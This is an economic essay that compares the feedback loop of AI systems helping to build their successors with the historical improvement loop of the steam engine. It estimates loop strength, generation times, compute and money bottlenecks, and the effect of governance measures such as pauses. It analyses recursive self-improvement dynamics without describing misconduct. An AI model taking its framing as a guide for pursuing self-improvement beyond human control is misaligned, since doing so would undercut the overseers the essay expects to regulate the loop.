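Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. If efficiency doubled, the better AI systems would raise research effort by a little under 50 per cent, and over time that extra effort would raise efficiency by about the same amount. The next round would add less. By the formula for repeated circuits, an outside improvement of 1 per cent would eventually grow to about 2.3 per cent. This is a large amplification, but it fades unless people keep adding researchers or compute.

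The 0.56 figure measures improvements in software rather than price cuts, so the closest steam equivalent is the record of Cornish engines, whose yearly gain in duty fell as they improved. AI's loop looks much stronger on that comparison too.

### Why the 9 per cent is rough

The poll's fourfold figure is the easiest number to doubt. If AI only doubled researchers' output, the gain per point would be about 4 per cent. The calculation also combines two models, since the fourfold figure refers to Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

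People are also only one part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Their rule is that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, so making staff four times as productive would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold.

The return to research is just as uncertain, but the error could go the other way. One estimate that covers every stage of development has efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. Forethought cites a closely related estimate of 1.2 for the return to research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table changes one assumption at a time.

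| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| AI doubles staff output instead of quadrupling it | 15 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| Staff make up only a third of research effort | 15 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.19 |
| Return to research of 0.4 | 38 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.23 |
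| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7 per cent | 9 per cent | 1.2 |
| Return to research of 3.6 | 4 per cent | 9 per cent | 2.0 |

Both adjustments for staff lower the estimate and are well supported, so the loop's strength over this period was more likely below 0.56 than above it. But the return to research is uncertain enough that nobody can rule out a strength above 1.

The figure for *c* assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but there is evidence that they have helped most in the largest training runs. If so, a company with a fixed amount of compute would gain less from a new algorithm than the calculation implies.

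### Is the loop getting stronger?

The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, so the gain per point may have risen recently. If, for example, the first doubling of researchers' output took 12 points and the second took 4 (invented figures), the gain would have risen from about 6 per cent per point to 17 per cent, above the threshold, while the average stayed at 9.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the growth partly reflects how little OpenAI had used agents before.

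Spending jumped similarly. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, up from close to zero in February by Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's chart. His best guess is that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led researchers to use much more AI within weeks. How much their research improved is still unknown.

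Another calculation suggests that the loop is further from the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that *u* should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by a number that measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, agents would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. These estimates date from 2023, and no company publishes the share it spends on running agents.

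The loop could also weaken as AI takes over more of the work. If AI improves only one of two necessary processes, and each uses half of the compute, cutting that process's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow until AI could also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts in tasks with easily checked results, like making existing programs run faster. A loop that improves mainly these narrow skills could accelerate with little benefit to the rest of the economy.

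Shortages of data or compute for experiments could slow it too. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra in response to a security risk, and the computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other experiments, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. This suggests that compute was scarce, with plenty of other experiments waiting for it.

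Fast progress alone does not show that the loop has passed 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by comparing how much AI helps research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In his model, a company can speed up progress by hiring more researchers or buying more chips without crossing the threshold. A loop that has just passed the threshold also grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

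He adds that several companies together can pass the threshold even if none does alone. Suppose two companies each have a loop strength of 0.6, and improvements also pass between them with a strength of 0.5 in each direction (invented figures). Their combined strength is then 1.1. The 0.56 should not simply be raised to account for this, because the efficiency data come from many companies' models and may already include some of this sharing.

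### What money adds

The figure of 0.56 holds compute constant, but a company with a better AI system can usually afford more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition that includes this financial loop, though they have not yet estimated it. Leaving out data and the compute used for research, it is:

software loop strength + *m* × 6.5 > 1

Here *m* is the proportional increase in a company's budget from each extra point on the index. With a software loop strength of 0.56, the total passes 1 if each point raises the budget by about 7 per cent.

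AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to data they cite. Over the roughly year and a half between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is growth of about 10 per cent for each of the 16 points. Taken at face value, these figures would give the financial loop a strength of about 0.67. The two loops together would then exceed 1, though neither does alone.

This is probably too high, because some of the revenue growth came from companies finding new customers and buying more chips to serve them, rather than from better models. The formula also assumes that a bigger budget buys proportionally more compute, which would not hold if every company wanted more chips at once and pushed up the price.

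Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. That investment depends on what investors expect the companies to earn, so the financial loop can grow faster than the benefits to customers. It could also weaken quickly if investors lowered their expectations.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

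## Would a compute loop run faster than the steam loop did?

The software part of the AI loop probably runs much faster than the steam loop did. An improvement in AI can go into a new model, and that model can be used in research, in perhaps six months, whereas the steam loop took 64 years for its first circuit and 36 for its second. But chip factories and power supplies still take years to build. Researchers disagree about whether AI research needs ever more compute. If it does, the loop will slow to the speed of construction.

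### Why a loop cannot outrun its generation time

Above a strength of 1, a feedback loop accelerates without outside help. Many economic models describe this with an equation in which the growth of AI capability, *A*, depends on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*

If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. With *r* = 2 and *A* starting at 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation is meant to describe the growth before some limit stops it.

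Ord's objection is that the equation lets every tiny improvement feed back at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help them. Suppose that each circuit takes six months and adds *A*² to *A*:

| Time | Circuits completed | *A* | Growth in the last circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
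| 18 months | 3 | 42 | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold |
| 2½ years | 5 | 3.3 million | 1,807-fold |

This growth is faster than any exponential, because each circuit multiplies *A* by more than the last one did. *A* still remains finite at every date, because only a finite number of circuits can be completed by then. Under the continuous equation, with time counted in circuits, *A* would become infinite after the first six months.

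To reach infinity, a loop has to complete infinitely many circuits in a finite time, so its generation time must shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers working on faster computers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The table shows how a minimum generation time changes the result.

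| Time | Speed with no minimum | With a minimum of 3 months | With a minimum of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3½ years | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | | 512 | 16 |

With a three-month minimum, the growth rate stops rising once it reaches 16-fold a year. If each circuit added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth would become linear.

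The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the second circuit takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

The steam loop shows that it can be misleading to assume each circuit will keep shortening by the same proportion. Its second circuit took 56 per cent as long as its first. If that pattern had continued, the loop would have completed infinitely many circuits by about 1858. Two circuits are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have rebuilt mines and foundries in the few days that later circuits would have lasted.

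As a loop speeds up, the steps that cannot be shortened take up a larger share of its time. Suppose, for illustration, a company spends nine months developing a model and three months training it. If AI does the development ten times faster, the loop falls from 12 months to 3.9, so it runs about three times as fast. Even if development took no time, training would still take three months.

Ord suggests a plausible path for AI with four phases. Progress starts as a steady exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens the time each loop takes. Once that time cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then slows as AI nears some ceiling. He warns that even the milder versions of this path could be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would take one year.

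### How long does each AI loop take?

Estimates of these times are rough. Forethought gives figures from March 2025 for training, chips and chip factories. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes six months to feed back through a finished successor, or about four months to a year in his other scenarios, but he did not measure this delay. The table compares these figures with the nearest steps in the steam loop.

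| Step in the AI loop | Time | Nearest step in the steam loop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Days to months | Smeaton's tests on Newcomen's design | About 3 years |
| Training a new leading model | About 3 months | Building an engine | About 1 year |
| Getting new chip technology into production | Many months | Getting the Soho boring mill to work | Nearly 3 years |
| Building a data centre and its power supply | Probably a year or more | Sinking a shaft and building the Elsecar engine | 1 to 2 years |
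| Building a chip factory | Years | Restarting Darby's derelict furnace | About 1 year |
| Inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines | Decades | Waiting for the separate condenser | 53 years |
| Full circuit | About 6 months for software | Full circuit | 64 years, then 36 |

The entry for data centres is a guess. Burtsev says only that power, cooling, networks and buildings expand at the speed of construction.

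Physical work has not become much faster. A chip factory takes longer to build than a Newcomen engine did, though it is far more complicated. The fundamental inventions behind chip-making can also take as long as Watt's condenser took. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. The AI loop is fast because its software part can repeat without waiting for new factories or chip-making inventions.

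Some AI loops are even shorter. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Similarly, a colliery engineman could adjust his engine's valves every day, but those adjustments would never have produced a separate condenser.

Generation time also limits how fast a loop can amplify an improvement once it has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, however much research a company does, the extra capability from an improvement cannot double faster than every:

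generation time × ln 2 / ln *R*

Here *R* is his version of loop strength. If *R* were 1.2 (an invented figure), the effect of an improvement would take at least 1.9 years to double with a six-month generation time, and at least 137 years with the steam loop's 36-year generation time.

Measured rates of improvement also suggest that a compute loop would run faster. The best steam engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 and 1.5 pounds in about 1891, so coal use halved roughly every 34 years. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training time therefore halved about every nine months, some 45 times as fast as coal use did. People did most of the research in both cases, so these rates reflect each field's overall progress and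 don't show how much of it came from the loop.

### Can software keep improving on the same chips?

The software loop can only stay fast if researchers can keep finding improvements without many more chips. The argument that they can starts from how AI companies get their extra researchers. The amount of work that AI systems can do is roughly:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord shows that if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates when λ + φ is greater than 1. This condition is equivalent to a return to research above 1, and Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 is slightly above that threshold.

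But a researcher also needs chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If there were a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *E* the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today, and labour accounts for a third of research costs, total research effort is:

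(⅓*L*^ρ + ⅔*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is 1, the formula becomes *L*^⅓ × *E*^⅔. The table increases labour and keeps *E* fixed. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | None |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | None |

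If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research output, no matter how many AI researchers are added. Researchers can increasingly make up for scarce experiments if the elasticity is above 1, for example by choosing better ones.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If small tests reliably show what will work in a large model, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But if only tests near full size are informative, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful tests as models grow.

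According to one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, progress in the main phase of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on companies building larger models. If they stopped, software might improve more slowly, even with plenty of AI researchers.

Data could be another bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of training data. Companies can do much of that filtering only once. Others think better algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, so a shortage need not stop progress. Some software also has little room left to improve, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

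Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they produce. This would be expensive, but a company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Without such data, a burst of progress on existing chips seems easier to defend than a long software-only acceleration. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst before progress slows. At one doubling every three months, that burst would last about two and a half years.

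### Chips, power and money

If AI companies do need more compute, they need several things together. An AI processor is little use without memory chips, which often come from different factories, or without a building and electricity. The number of AI computers a company can run is therefore:

least of (processors, memory, buildings, power)

Here each input is measured by the number of computers it could support. Halving the time it takes to build processors would not help a company that was waiting for a power line.

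Burtsev models this with a large jump in AI capability that requires 100 times as much compute. He assumes that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase would take under four years. But in his fastest software scenario, the jump takes less than six months, so even at the recent growth rate, hardware would hold AI back unless companies had a lot of spare capacity.

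The recent growth in compute may not last either. The compute used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, partly because companies have spent more on it. If AI spending were 1 per cent of world income and tripled every year (both invented figures), it would exceed world income in just over four years. Cheaper chips would allow compute to grow for longer, and AI could make the economy grow faster. But if the economy didn't speed up soon enough, companies would "run out of GDP", as Cunningham and colleagues put it.

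Stationary steam engines took far too small a share of national income to come near this limit, though railways were a much heavier investment. The AI loop is more exposed to the limit than the steam loop was, because a lack of money might force it to slow down while it was still technically able to speed up.

The limits on total computing power are much further away. Forethought very roughly estimates that better technology could make chips about a million times more efficient, and that people could produce about 100,000 times as many using energy captured on Earth. A slow hardware loop could therefore eventually have a larger effect than a fast software loop that soon ran out of improvements.

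### Limits that people choose

Governments, companies and local residents can also slow the loop deliberately. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Cunningham and colleagues also expect more political resistance than they once might have, because the Trump administration had favoured a hands-off approach but reacted to Claude Mythos Preview with new policies.

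AI companies also restrict their own work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Most of the chips this freed went to other experiments, so the restriction changed what researchers worked on more than how much work they did.

Ord lists stronger measures that laws, industry agreements or company policies could impose, including limits on how fast AI capability can grow, pauses when it reaches certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. He also suggests making companies report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

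A pause matters more in a fast loop. A two-month pause would lengthen a six-month circuit by a third, but would barely have changed the steam loop's 36-year circuit. But if only one company pauses, its rivals can continue, and it may later adopt what they have found. Burtsev's model allows improvements to circulate between companies in this way, so one company's pause need not bring the combined loop below its threshold.

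A political choice also limited the steam loop. Parliament extended Watt's patent, and people still disagree about how much that slowed the steam engine's progress.

### Does history suggest that AI will be slow?

Large technological changes have usually been slow, even when people could see where they were heading. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen built his engine. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between stations and customers. Electric motors did little for factories until their owners rearranged the machines, which no longer had to stand along a shaft driven by one big engine. If AI follows this pattern, it will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly.

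Crafts (2021) compared steam, electricity and information technology in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*. All three had large effects on productivity, but only after a delay, which was long for steam and electricity. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he explains that such delays occur because businesses need time to reorganise, learn and make other investments. He says it is "quite plausible" that AI's effects will also be delayed.

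The delays before new technologies affect productivity have been getting shorter, though. Kishtainy writes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) that the gains from information technology were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effect of steam. He expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

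In his 2020 paper, Crafts gives two reasons for steam's slowness. The price of steam power fell much more slowly than the price of computing, and engineers did not understand the science of the engine well. The price difference favours AI, but limited scientific understanding may slow it too, because Cunningham and colleagues describe the scientific study of AI capabilities as being in its infancy.

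The main reply to the argument from history is that people had to do the work of adopting earlier technologies, which slowed their spread, while a capable AI system could do much of that work itself. A factory owner had to redesign his building around an electric motor, but a skilled new employee can learn how a firm works and become useful within weeks. If AI becomes more like the employee than the motor, firms could adopt it much faster. They could also copy a trained system at once, instead of training each worker separately.

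How well this reply holds depends on how capable the AI is. A system that can replace workers avoids the delay while they change how they do their jobs, but one that only helps them does not. Much of the economy also depends on physical work. Kishtainy points out that AI would have to learn to cut hair and comfort crying toddlers before it could take over completely. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for whether the economy is heading towards unlimited growth, and most of their conditions are far from being met.

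The history is also better evidence about how long a technology takes to change the economy than about how fast its feedback loop runs. The steam loop had completed two circuits by 1812, decades before steam made much difference to average productivity. AI companies can use a new model in their own research before most other firms have tried it, so their loop could speed up while national statistics barely changed. Slow adoption would still matter eventually, because customers and investors have to pay for the chips.

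Forecasters surveyed before the latest models came out thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In a survey published by METR in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts can all be reasonable, because an AI system might be able to build its successor without tripling the speed of progress.

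### Where the comparison with steam fails

The people who improved the steam engine were outside the loop. A better engine did not help Watt think of the separate condenser, and doubling the number of engines did not double the number of engineers. More orders led to more trained builders, but only as fast as apprentices could learn the trade. A compute loop can add AI researchers as soon as there are chips to run them, which removes the main cause of the steam loop's long waits between inventions. But people still choose most of the problems and check the results, and if that checking cannot be sped up, it will set a minimum time for each generation.

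Each steam engine also needed its own cylinder, boiler and building, and someone who knew how to put it up. A company can install a better AI model on thousands of existing computers with little more work than on one. But every running copy uses computing power, so once the existing chips are fully used, another copy requires more chips. From then on, AI labour can grow only as fast as chip production or further efficiency gains allow.

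Finally, nobody was trying to keep the steam loop going. Mine owners wanted dry pits, and ironmasters wanted cheaper fuel. Wilkinson came closest, since he seems to have bored cylinders for Watt partly to get an engine for his own furnace, but there is no sign that he planned to use the iron to make a better engine. AI companies talk openly about using each system to build the next, so they can look for the slowest step and work on it, whereas half a century passed before anyone worked out why Newcomen's engine wasted so much steam.

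Making self-improvement a goal does not make the remaining ideas easier to find, and it gives other people something to object to. In 1775 Parliament was deciding how long James Watt should control his engine. A government that restricts self-improving AI would be intervening in the loop itself, and would have to act within a few cycles of noticing that the loop had sped up.
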